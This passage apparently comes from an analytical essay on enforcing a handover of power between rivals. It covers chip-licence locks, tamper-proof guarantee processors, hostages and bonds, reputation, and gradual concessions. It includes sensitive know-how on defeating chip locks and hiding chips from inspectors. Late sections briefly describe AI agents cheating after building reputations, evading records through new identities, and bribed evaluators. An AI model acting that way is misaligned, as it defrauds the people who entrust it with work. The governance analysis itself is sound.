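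Harack and colleagues suggest one way to make such exposure more acceptable. Countries could train new models in large data centres at known locations, where a rival could attack them, but run military models in shipping containers that they move around in secret. Sealed monitoring equipment would report what the chips in a container were doing without revealing the container's location. A country that left the agreement would put its future models at risk but not its current defences, so its rival would have less to gain by striking first. Harack and colleagues call the containers highly speculative. In a draw for computing power, the containers would leave the loser with a hidden reserve, although the winner would know how large it was.

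### From locks on bombs to licences for chips

If chips stay in their owner's country, a foreign host can't seize them, but the owner might. The United States faced a similar problem around 1960, when it kept nuclear bombs on its NATO allies' aircraft. American inspectors found a fully armed plane on a German runway with a German pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

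The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. These locks became known as permissive action links. In an attached memo, President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims in order of difficulty: stopping a deranged individual, meeting the legal requirements for American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. The recommended lock was an electromechanical switch that needed a numerical code. Wiesner thought it would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops. But it could not fully achieve the last aim until engineers developed weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock.

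Escrow needs that last and hardest kind of protection. The National Security Archive lists "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" among the dangers that the locks addressed, but an ally would have had to defy American forces nearby. The loser of a draw would have the locked chips in its own buildings, with its own engineers and no time pressure. Later permissive action links permanently disable a weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass the lock.

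Chips also have to work every day, whereas a nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life. The usual proposal is an operating licence that runs out. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a licence that permits a set amount of computing, like credit on a prepaid electricity meter. The chip uses up the licence as it computes, then slows down or stops until it gets another.

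Ansari describes a detailed circuit design for this:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority replies with a new allowance and a digital signature that covers the number. Only the authority can produce this signature.
3. The chip checks the signature with a key that the manufacturer built into it, and adds the allowance.
4. The allowance shrinks as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the circuit switches off the part of the chip that it controls.

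The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Each chip would have thousands of these circuits, each controlling a different part of it, so an owner who got past one would gain little. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

A chip that needs a licence to run stops by itself if none arrives, so the authority doesn't have to reach the chip to stop it. That makes licences attractive for controlling exports. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends them, along with chips that lock if tampered with, but concedes that such measures are "not intended to achieve perfect security."

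*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious lock. A tamper-proof enclosure would contain the AI chip, its memory and a second computer called the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, where it could read the data and instructions going in and out and enforce rules about them. For example, it might prevent the chip from training a model above a certain size, or allow a model to leave only in encrypted form. It could also produce a signed statement that a model had used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. The processor would need regular updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip if one didn't arrive.

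If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the companion report on engineering, says this must happen before the attacker can get around the rules or extract the keys. The tamper sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger the destruction remotely. Even a thief who stole the signing keys could not order a country's chips to destroy themselves, which is an improvement on weapons fitted with explosive charges.

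In a draw, a use lock can disarm the loser but can't deliver its chips to the winner, because they stay in the loser's buildings. So the rivals would have to lock 75% of their chips instead of depositing 60%, as with weapons that a holder can only destroy. If licences last three months and the draw takes place the day after a renewal, the loser has almost three months of full computing power to use against the winner. It would be safer to have every licence expire at the moment of the draw and then renew only the winner's.

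### Who signs the licences

Whoever controls the licences has the power of an escrow holder, even without possessing the chips. Harack and colleagues compare three arrangements. If each country licenses its own chips while the other watches, either can leave the agreement and keep all its computing power. If each licenses the other's chips, either can shut down much of the other's computing, which they liken to the mutual vulnerability of nuclear deterrence. In the third arrangement, several parties share the power to sign licences, but if five keys in five places are all required, an attacker can prevent any further licences by destroying one.

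*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a system of shared control in detail. A few major states or blocs would all have to sign any change to the rules, so no country could rewrite them for its own benefit. Each version of the rules would expire after a period such as three months, to make everyone install the next one.

If one approver refused to sign a new version, the old one would expire and every chip would stop. An approver that had secretly found a way around its own locks could shut down everyone else's chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer approvers, perhaps a majority, extend the current rules. But with three approvers, two could then withhold an extension to force concessions from the third. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly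 extend the old ones for some of its own chips. Chips could report which version they were running, though the government might claim that the missing chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping the signing keys in tamper-proof devices that number each signature and refuse to approve two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details.

They also consider a fallback in which chips without a current update could still run small jobs and models that the approvers had already accepted as safe. This would make a refusal much less harmful, but it would be difficult to build into early versions.

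These remedies don't work well for two rivals after a draw. If both must sign an extension, the loser can refuse and stop the winner's chips. If either can sign alone, the loser can keep its own chips running. The rivals could instead put their signatures in escrow. Before the draw, both would sign two updates, one that unlocked A's chips and shut down B's, and one that did the reverse. The escrow holder would release the update that matched the result. This assumes an update can also change who may sign the next one, since the loser must have no control over later updates. The holder would keep only two small files, and several custodians could hold them jointly so that none could release the wrong one alone.

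Each rival may also distrust locks made by the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest having each bloc design its own guarantee processor and putting both in every device. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs disagreed. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be strong. Inspectors at the factory would take apart a random sample, such as one device in a thousand. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and with 5,000 sabotaged devices the chance would be over 99%. The inspectors would still have to recognise the sabotage.

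### Keeping the balance of power

Aarne and Petrie look at ways to keep rivals roughly level, whereas a draw deliberately makes one of them stronger. They worry that a country with a small lead in AI could use it to speed up its own research until nobody could catch up, and that its rivals might attack before this happened. They discuss limits on training runs, on total computing power and on what models can do. They also consider making the leader share its best models. They note that enforcing this in hardware would be hard without a trusted third party to act like "an escrow provider."

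Another option is a mutual veto, under which each bloc could disable much of the others' computing by withholding licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect countries to use it often. It is meant to let countries that are behind bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. A country that is ahead would much rather promise something narrower, such as not undermining others' nuclear deterrents. But Aarne and Petrie point out that by the time someone invented an unforeseen way to break this promise, the others might be too weak to object. For the same reason, the leader may see little point in entering a draw at even odds.

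They use a simple model to ask whether such an agreement would last. Keeping the present balance is worth 1 to each side, and winning an AI race is worth *w*. Losing is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both sides, which a race causes with probability *r*. If the first side to break the agreement wins the race with probability *f*, assuming no catastrophe, then breaking it does not pay as long as

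*w*(1 − *r*)*f* < 1.

With *w* at 1.5 and *r* at 0.1, the agreement holds if *f* is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think that inspectors could detect a violation quickly enough to keep *f* below that limit. The limit depends heavily on *w* and falls to 0.56 at *w* = 2.

The loser of a draw is in a much worse position than a member of this agreement, because complying no longer preserves the balance. If complying is worth only 0.2 to the loser, it will break the agreement unless *f* is below 0.15. The loser would start the race with few working chips, so *f* should be low as long as the locks hold. But a lock strong enough for an arms control agreement may be too weak for a draw.

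### Breaking the lock before the other side can respond

People with physical access have defeated current hardware protections. CNAS says that the security features on commercial chips usually aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. A lock on the loser's chips therefore can't be relied on to last forever.

The lock only has to take longer to break than the other side needs to notice and respond. Ansari similarly argues that the standard should be reliable evidence of tampering, as with nuclear inspections, rather than a device that nobody can ever open. The time should be counted from when the loser starts on the locked chips to when it has enough of them working to fight. Time the loser spends practising in secret on other chips doesn't count, because nobody can notice it.

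Suppose each side has 100,000 chips and the rivals lock 90,000 of the loser's. With the usual numbers, the loser will fight once it has more than a quarter as many working chips as the winner, or 25,000. It already has 10,000, so it must unlock another 15,000. If its engineers have to open each enclosure by hand and can free 1,000 chips a day, this takes 15 days. Inspectors who visit every week would notice within seven days, which leaves the winner at least eight to respond. Monthly visits might come too late, and even weekly visits would be too infrequent if the engineers found a software flaw that unlocked every chip in an afternoon.

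Locking more than the minimum therefore gives the winner time. If the rivals had locked only 75,000 chips, the loser would already have had 25,000, and the winner would have had no time.

Aarne and Petrie point out that enforced rules can be less stable than monitoring alone. Under monitoring, both sides can use their chips freely, so if one breaks the agreement, the other can immediately do the same. Under enforced rules, a side that secretly learns to break the locks on its chips may gain a long lead while the other side's chips are still locked. A draw avoids this problem if it frees the winner's chips completely. But detecting tampering helps the winner only if it has a response ready, such as a credible threat to attack the sites where the tampering occurred.

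### What stays outside the deposit

Hosting and locking don't affect chips that the rivals never declared. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. That number is small compared with 100,000, but a government could hide many more. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on manufacturers' sales records. They expect it to find most AI chips fairly easily, because a few large companies own them, but they doubt anyone could prove that no secret government data centre exists.

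In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also prefer to track chips from the factory, because searching for secret data centres is unreliable. They think inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, since several such sites could train a large model together.

Some declared chips will also go missing, and a government could use real losses as cover for diverting others to a secret site. Licences help, because a missing chip stops working when its licence runs out, and the other side can check that nobody renews it. But this works only for chips with locks, and a very large number of chips without them already exist. A country that can make its own chips could also resume production of unlocked ones. That would take time and be hard to hide. Aarne and Petrie note that no country has the whole supply chain for advanced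 chips within its borders.

The loser also keeps any results it computed before the draw. A weapon design or a list of flaws in the winner's software is just as useful after the chips stop. Petrie and colleagues explain that a guarantee processor can't detect whether someone looking for software flaws means to repair or exploit them, so it could not have prevented this work.

The loser will probably have kept copies of its trained models too. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a loser with 10,000 working chips could not train a leading model quickly but might run many copies of a model it already has. Those copies could help its engineers get past the locks.

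Better algorithms have a similar effect, since they let a laboratory do more with the chips it has. Aarne and Petrie argue that this matters less than it seems, because the side with more chips can use the same improvements and stay ahead. That is true of improvements both sides know about. But if a loser with a quarter as many working chips as the winner privately doubles its efficiency, it has the equivalent of half as many, and its chance of winning rises from 0.20 to 0.33. Some dangers also don't depend on who is ahead. If better algorithms let the loser design a devastating weapon with the chips it has, the winner's larger stock may be little protection.

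### How much of this exists

Engineers have built some of the parts needed to hold computing power in escrow. Cloud companies let customers use chips in other countries, and recent Nvidia chips can prove to a remote computer which software they are running. Intel has sold processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later. But nobody appears to have used either chip design to hold chips in escrow between rivals. Ansari's ratings from April 2026 show how far the parts are from that use.

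| Part of an escrow for chips | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors who visit data centres | Available now |
| A registry of advanced chips | Near-term |
| Software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term |
| Licences that rely on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Licences and off-switches that can resist a government | Plausible, but no working prototype |
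| Enclosures with guarantee processors | Plausible, but no working prototype |
| Training runs that need several governments' signatures | Speculative |

Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that construction of a neutral data centre could begin immediately, although some of its security problems had no publicly known solution. The 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious, because both sides would need to be confident that none of the many firms in the supply chain had hidden a weakness in the chips. Gaining that confidence might take years of joint work. Some chip designs are open for anyone to inspect, but they are much slower than the best AI chips.

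Estimates of how long the locks would take vary. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that locks built into new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough of them were in use. If chip firms had started in April 2026, they would reach that point between late 2031 and early 2034. AI systems might shorten the design work, but data centres would still have to replace or refit their old chips.

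## Can a deposit of something else secure the handover?

Locks that could keep a government out of its own chips are still years away, and nobody has a comparable device for an army or know-how. Rivals who cannot put such assets in escrow could deposit bonds instead, and rely on the threat of losing the bond to make the loser hand over what it staked.

### Hostages and collateral

Businesses often secure promises this way. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, calls such deposits hostages and argues that they make some profitable trades possible. Suppose a supplier can make a part for $10 with ordinary machines. If it first spends $3 per part on equipment that suits only one customer, it can make the part for another $5, or $8 in all. The customer might cancel after the supplier has bought the equipment, so without security the supplier will stick to ordinary machines. If the customer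 agrees to pay $8 on delivery or forfeit $3 for cancelling, the supplier recovers its spending whether or not the customer cancels. The customer will then cancel only when the part is worth less to it than the $5 still needed to make it.

Williamson applied the same idea to rival oil companies that supply each other with fuel in different regions. Each depends on the other's deliveries, so each risks losing them if it stops its own.

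A deposit also gives its holder a reason to cheat. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, imagines a buyer who pays a deposit on a hundred bushels of rice. The seller can keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer instead sends an eldest son to stay with the seller until the rice is paid for, the seller gains nothing by keeping the son. Williamson makes the same point with a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. The king should send the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

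In *Contract Law and the State of Nature*, Kronman (1985) described four ways to secure promises that no state will enforce. A hostage matters to the giver but is of little use to the holder. Collateral, such as gold, is valuable to both, so it compensates the holder if the promise is broken but also tempts the holder not to return it. In hand-tying, people arrange to suffer a loss if they break a promise, or make breaking it impossible, without handing anything over. In a union, the two sides combine their interests so that neither has much to gain by cheating the other.

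Medieval families used several of these methods together. The historian Weikert writes that when warring groups made a treaty, a betrothal or marriage served much the same purpose as a hostage. If two AI systems built a joint successor, it would be a union in Kronman's sense.

When two rivals have no court to enforce their deal, a hostage is usually safer than collateral. The winner of the draw wants the stake much more than compensation, and a holder has no reason to invent a violation to keep something it can't use. But the holder can't easily tell how much the giver values the hostage. In England's twelfth-century civil war, John Marshal promised to surrender Newbury Castle to King Stephen if no help arrived within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. Marshal used the three days to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, Marshal replied that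 he could have more sons.

Stephen had overestimated how much Marshal valued the hostage, and then could not bring himself to kill William. Friedman compares this with the Norse myth of the wolf Fenrir, who let the gods bind him only while the god Tyr kept a hand in his mouth. When the gods refused to release him, Fenrir, unlike Stephen, carried out his threat and bit the hand off. But the gods had wanted him bound more than they wanted Tyr to keep his hand.

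### How large a bond must be

In the simplest case, anyone who breaks the promise is certain to lose the hostage. The promise is then credible if the hostage is worth more to its giver than breaking the promise (Raub 2009, *Commitments by Hostage Posting*).

The loser of a draw gains *qV* − *c* on average by fighting, where *q* is its chance of winning, *V* is the value of the stake and *c* is its cost of fighting. If it has deposited a bond worth *B* to it, and would forfeit the bond with probability *π* for fighting, it complies when

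*qV* − *c* ≤ *πB*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *c* is 20 and the two sides are equally strong, so *q* is 0.5. Fighting is worth 30 to the loser. If the loser is certain to forfeit the bond (*π* = 1), a bond of 30 is just enough.

But a loser that fights and wins may be strong enough to take the bond back. It then forfeits the bond only if it is defeated, so the right-hand side becomes *π*(1 − *q*)*B* and the bond has to be 60. If a defeated loser has only a 50% chance of forfeiting the bond (*π* = 0.5), the bond has to be 120, which is more than the stake is worth.

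Several things could make *π* low. The holder may relent, as Stephen did, or may fear what the loser would do in return. The two sides may also dispute who broke the agreement first, as the United States and Iran did in July 2026.

Bonds work much better when the rivals can also deposit part of their forces. In the following table, each side deposits the same share of its forces and the winner gets both deposits. The contest function is the same as before, with *m* = 1.

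| Share of forces deposited | Loser's chance of winning | Bond needed if the loser is sure to forfeit it | Bond needed if a victorious loser takes it back | Bond needed if a defeated loser also keeps it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 20 | 33 | 67 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 | 14 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a bond, each side would have to deposit 0.6 of its forces. If each can deposit only 0.4, a bond of 29 makes up the difference even in the least favourable column. The smaller deposit of forces also makes the holder less dangerous.

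In practice, people limit what they risk on a promise. Some employers require staff who leave early to repay the cost of their training, but usually only part of it. One reason is that accidents happen, such as an employee falling ill. The formula might suggest that rivals should post enormous bonds, but Raub points out that this is an implausible consequence of the simplest model, in which someone who intends to keep a promise should be willing to risk anything on it.

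A rival that intends to comply may similarly worry that the holder will wrongly find it in breach. Suppose the holder confiscates the bond nine times in ten if the loser fights, and one time in ten if it complies. Only the difference of 0.8 affects the loser's choice, so a bond that would be 30 with an error-free holder has to be 37.5. A loser that complies still loses 3.75 on average. If the holder were no more likely to confiscate the bond when the loser fights than when it complies, no bond would work.

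The holder must also be able to return the bond. Raub quotes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper wants to release a prisoner but fears the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner could confess to something shameful, which the kidnapper could reveal if the prisoner talked. This deters the prisoner, but the kidnapper can't return the secret, so the prisoner may face blackmail for life. Governments that exchanged damaging secrets as bonds would have the same problem.

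### When the stake is nearly everything

A party can only deposit what it has. In the equal contest over a stake worth 100, each side needs other property worth 60 to deposit if the loser could fight the handover, win, and take its bond back. That is realistic for two rich countries disputing an island. But if the stake is a country itself, worth 1,000, and fighting still costs 20, the bond has to be 960, and few governments have other property worth nearly as much as their country.

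If the stake is the government itself, even a large bond of state assets gives its leaders no reason to hand over power. Suppose a government deposits its foreign reserves, loses the draw and peacefully hands over power. The holder must then return the reserves to the country's government, which the winner now runs, so the defeated leaders get nothing back. They would have to deposit something that would still belong to them out of office, such as their private fortunes. Even those would mean little to leaders who expected the winner to execute them, so the bond would probably need to come with a safe place of exile.

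Someone other than the loser can fund the deposit. If foreign governments deposit 30 and promise it to the loser after a complete handover, the loser of the equal contest has the same reason to comply as if it had deposited a bond of 30 itself. The loser doesn't have to own anything at the start, and the foreign governments can keep the money far enough away that a loser who fights and wins still can't get it.

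### A deposit to reassure weaker rivals

A government may also need to reassure rivals it could soon defeat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what would happen if the United States seemed likely to develop far more powerful AI than anyone else. Other governments might fear that it would use this advantage to destroy their independence, and might attack while they still could. Patell and Guest are not certain that such overwhelming power is possible, but the fear of it could be enough to start a war. They therefore look for ways the United States could credibly promise restraint.

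Under their proposal, which involves no draw, the United States would be in the position of a winner whose rivals fear what it will do next. It would deposit money, other assets or computing power with a third party, and get them back only if it kept its promise.

Patell and Guest explain why a deposit could work when other expensive gestures would not. If the United States spent a fortune to show good faith, the money would be gone whatever it did later, so even an aggressive government would spend it to avoid being attacked before its AI was ready. A deposit still affects the government's choice once it has the AI, because it would lose the deposit by attacking. In their model, even an aggressive government keeps its promise if the deposit is worth at least as much as what the government would gain from dominance.

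The model assumes that an aggressive government would certainly lose its deposit. A country with a 0.9 chance of winning a stake worth 100, at a cost of 20, expects to gain 70 by fighting, so under the bond formula a deposit of 70 would offset the gain. If the country could take its deposit back after winning, it would lose the deposit only one time in ten, and the deposit would have to be worth 700. If victory were certain, no deposit would be large enough to deter it.

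Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with their proposal: when to return the deposit, how large to make it, and how to stop the United States from taking it back.

If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, or when American AI reached a certain level, the United States could wait until then and attack the next day. One remedy is to keep the deposit in escrow indefinitely, but choose something the United States can still use while it is there. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips hosted abroad. American companies could keep using them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Another remedy is to return the deposit long after American AI reaches the agreed level, which would give rivals a period of relative safety in which to negotiate a new international order or catch up.

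The chips would be an unusual bond because losing them would weaken the United States as well as punish it. But the host would also like to have the chips, which makes them collateral rather than a hostage. The loss might also come too late, after the United States had used the chips to design a decisive weapon.

The right size for the deposit is equally hard to settle. Congress would probably reject a very large deposit, but a small one would not deter an aggressive government. AI could also make the country so rich that a deposit that looks huge now would later seem trivial. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3% of what the American economy produces in a year, but would be only 0.3% if the economy grew tenfold.

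Patell and Guest tentatively suggest depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artifacts. These resemble hostages, because Americans might value them highly while the holder would find them hard to sell. But rivals could easily overestimate, as Fenrir did, how much a government bent on dominance would care about losing them. The other suggestion is to increase the deposit as the economy grows. The United States would then have to make its largest deposits when it was strongest and could most easily refuse, although a missed deposit would at least warn its rivals.

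To make it harder to take the deposit back by force, Patell and Guest would have the third party destroy it as soon as it saw the United States attacking a rival. The United States would then have to attack the rival and the third party at the same time. They call this only a partial solution, and it depends on the third party noticing the attack quickly. A third party ready to destroy the deposit at short notice might also do so by mistake or because somebody had faked an attack.

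A machine could carry out the destruction instead. Patell and Guest describe automatic degradation, in which a reliable signal that the United States had struck first would trigger the locking or destruction of some important US assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. A sympathetic holder could not spare the offender, because no person would decide whether to carry out the threat. However, the machine would also be hard to stop if it was wrong.

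The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China could not veto the return, but they refused to accept it as valid, and the rule could not make them enforce the sanctions.

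Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such a deposit today, and they are not sure it should. They are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain about American power or intentions. If a rival would lose 20 in a preventive war and 100 under American domination, it should attack only if it thinks domination is more than 20% likely. A deposit that lowered its estimate from 30% to 15% would therefore prevent the war, even if the deposit would not restrain every possible American government.

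This is a good argument for modest deposits, but a public offer could also raise the estimate by suggesting that dominance was near. Patell and Guest worry that new rules for secret AI weapons programs could have the same effect, and a huge deposit would be much more conspicuous than such rules.

### What AI agents deposit when they trade

AI agents already use escrow for ordinary business. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue an agent, and an agent that breaks a contract faces little punishment beyond termination. Smart contracts avoid the need for a lawsuit.

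*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes one such contract, part of the Agent Commerce Protocol, that handles real payments. The client's payment for a job goes into a shared escrow contract. If the job succeeds, the contract pays the agent that did the work, minus fees for the platform and an evaluator. If the job fails or time runs out, the contract refunds the client.

Only the client deposits anything here. An agent that fails to deliver loses its payment and its effort, but nothing it already owned. Smart contracts can also require deposits from both sides. The documentation for Solidity, a language for writing them, includes a teaching example in which a buyer and a seller each lock up twice the price of an item. For an item that costs $100, each deposits $200. All $400 stays locked until the buyer confirms that the item has arrived, and then the contract returns $100 to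 the buyer and pays the seller $300.

The seller has a good reason to send the item, and the buyer has a good reason to confirm its arrival. But once the buyer has the item, they could refuse to confirm unless the seller pays extra. If they never agree, the buyer loses the $100 refund and the seller loses $300, so the seller may give in. If rivals secured a handover this way, the winner would have similar power over the loser.

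Larger deposits also make honest business more expensive. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) includes this trade-off in a model of agents that can lose a deposit for cheating. At an interest rate of 5%, for example, a permanent deposit of $1,000 costs an agent's owner $50 a year even if the agent never cheats.

Someone also has to decide whether an agent has earned its payment. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, warns that evaluators are as open to bribery and secret common ownership as other mediators between agents. Its remedies include choosing evaluators at random and making them deposit bonds too. But then someone must decide when an evaluator should forfeit its bond.

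*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) tries to replace this judgment with mathematical proof. The client and the agent sign a contract written in a formal language. A third party that both trust runs a checkpoint, which allows each of the agent's actions only if a proof shows that the action satisfies the contract. The checkpoint can hold the payment until the agent proves that it has finished, then release the money without asking the client. The guarantee also covers malicious agents, because the checkpoint doesn't depend on the agent's intentions.

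This approach depends on the two parties writing down what they actually want, which *Proof-Carrying Contracts* calls a substantial task in itself. A formal contract can easily require that a program pass certain tests, but it would be much harder to write one that detected when a general had really given up command of an army.

Some proposals would have agents deposit computing power instead of money. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) describes a system that limits each agent's business according to its results in reliability tests. Agents could back their promises with compute bonds, deposits of processor time or credits for running AI models. An agent would forfeit its bond if it broke a contract or if its test results fell too far. Baxi also suggests holding an agent's reward in escrow until someone has checked the work.

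Nobody has tested compute bonds. Baxi leaves the detailed design to later work and says the whole system still needs simulations or a pilot. Baxi proves that an agent's total penalties can't exceed the limit for its level of reliability, but the proof assumes that some mechanism enforces the limits, so it can't show that a compute bond would enforce them. Processor time is also collateral, since almost any holder could use it.

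A bond for an AI agent has to come from an owner to whom losing it would matter. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that people usually create language-model agents for a single task and then discard them, so penalties on the agent itself have no effect. The owner is still around after the task and can lose money.

These deposits protect a client who might pay for bad work, or an agent's owner who might not get paid. They give much less protection when the agent can take something worth far more than its deposit. A $1,000 bond is plenty for a $200 job but very little for an agent with access to a $1 million bank account.

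Financial markets deal with changing risks by making traders add to their deposits. Fortune (2026) reports on researchers who compare the protection that agents' customers need to these margin requirements and to builders' performance bonds. A clearinghouse, which stands between traders and guarantees their deals, can demand more margin as a trader's possible losses grow, and can close the trader's positions if the trader doesn't pay. The rising deposit that Patell and Guest suggest would lack this safeguard, since nobody could close out the positions of a superpower that stopped paying.

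### Reputation as a bond that nobody holds

The prospect of future business can keep both a holder and the parties themselves honest. Unlike a deposit, it needs no holder who might steal it. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, show that it can keep merchants honest even if any two of them seldom meet, as long as each can find out how the others have behaved.

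"The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade" argues that private judges at medieval trade fairs gave merchants information about possible partners' past conduct. In the model, a merchant pays a judge to find out whether a possible partner has failed to pay an earlier judgment, and refuses to trade if so. The judge cannot force a cheat to pay compensation, but the cheat pays anyway because an unpaid judgment would drive away future partners.

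A merchant whose future business is worth 90 would give it up to steal 100, but not to steal 50. Raub calls a temptation that large a "golden opportunity," and the chance to keep a country after losing a draw for it would often be that large.

If everyone knew which fair would be the last, nobody would have a reason to be honest there. Merchants would then have nothing to lose by cheating at the fair before it, and so on back to the first fair. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) observe that, for this reason, repeated dealings often support cooperation only if they have no known end.

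AI agents can be tied even more loosely to their reputations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity unless something ties it to the old one. A good record can be dangerous too. In *Tempting the Agent*, a better reputation brings an agent more business, but the agent can still cheat once and take what clients have entrusted to it. An owner could therefore spend years building an agent's reputation to make one large theft.

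Between governments, much depends on whether the others can still punish one that breaks its word. Patell and Guest think that a country with overwhelming AI might no longer need the international system and might care little what others thought of it. Its own voters might not object to breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if they benefited. They still expect a broken promise to do the country some harm, since it might prefer being admired to ruling by force, but Patell and Guest doubt that this alone would make it keep its promises.

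The loser of a draw faces a smaller version of the same choice. Suppose it values its reputation at 40 and fighting for the stake at 30. If it would certainly lose its reputation by fighting, it complies. But foreign governments often end up dealing with whoever wins a civil war. If victory would restore its reputation, a loser with an even chance of winning has an expected loss of only 20, so it fights.

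## Can power be handed over in small steps instead?

Bonds and reputations restrain a loser only if it fears losing something besides the stake. Rivals could instead hand over the stake in steps so small that the loser never finds one worth fighting over. The stake would then pass directly between them, so they would need neither a bond nor an escrow holder.

The usual objection is that each concession makes the receiver stronger, so it will demand more, and a giver who foresees this may as well fight at the first demand. The standard example is the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Germany occupied most of the rest within six months. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models this fear and finds it justified only under certain conditions.

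### Slices too small to fight over

In Fearon's model, two states, A and B, share a territory. In each period, A takes whatever share it likes, and B either accepts or starts a war that eliminates one of them. Each side's odds of winning depend on how much land it had in the previous period. B therefore has its old strength if it fights at once but will be weaker if it waits. A cannot promise to limit its later demands.

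Suppose each side has half the land, and its chance of winning a war equals its share. The whole territory yields 1 per period, and both sides value the next period's yield at 90% of this period's, so owning everything forever is worth 10. Fighting reduces B's payoff by 2. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.

If A takes another 0.02 and B accepts, B gets 0.48 this period. In the next period, B could expect 0.48 × 10 − 2 = 2.8 from fighting, which is worth 2.52 today. The two add up to 3 again, so B has no reason to fight. A can repeat this until it has everything, after 25 periods. In general, the largest slice A can take is *c*(1 − *δ*)², where *c* is B's cost of war and *δ* is the weight B gives to the next period (0.9 here).

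Fear of later demands does make B more stubborn. If land had no effect on military strength, B would give up 0.2 immediately, but here it takes ten periods to give up that much. B still does not fight, because it keeps using the remaining land in the meantime.

The result depends on how strongly land affects the odds. The table below uses the same costs and an even starting split. The slope is the change in A's chance of winning per unit of land gained when the two sides are roughly equal.

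| Slope | First slice | Later slices | Where A stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.036 | Each 9% smaller than the last | Just short of 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.020 | All the same size | With everything |
| 2 | 0.011 | Each about 5% larger, until A can take the rest at once | With everything |

In the first row, defence is easy, so B still has a 30% chance of winning a war when it has only a tenth of the land. At that point it would rather fight than give up more. A gradual transfer would therefore never deliver the whole stake that the winner of a draw is supposed to get.

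A receives the slices because it makes the demands, and nothing in the model would send them to the winner of a draw instead. But Fearon also considers a version in which both sides state their demands at the same time and go to war if the demands are incompatible. If each side's chance of winning the war equals its share, almost any path can hold as long as it moves slowly enough, so a draw could choose the path. This doesn't work when the slope is steep and the two sides are clearly unequal. Peaceful concessions then tend to go to the stronger side whatever the bargaining procedure, so a weaker side that won the draw could not collect its prize this way.

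Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, likewise find that a continuous stream of payments appeases an aggressor better than a lump sum, because an aggressor that is still owed payments can lose them by threatening again. They show that a stream can keep the peace even if the payments shift the balance of power, but it may fail if the parties dislike risk.

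War becomes possible again when power changes in jumps. Fearon imagines two states, A and B, on either side of a river. Each can defend itself as long as it holds its own bank. If A is somewhat stronger and would rather fight than accept the river as the border, B cannot satisfy it by giving up a little land on B's side, because that land would let A conquer the rest. Both would be better off if A could commit to stopping there, but it can't.

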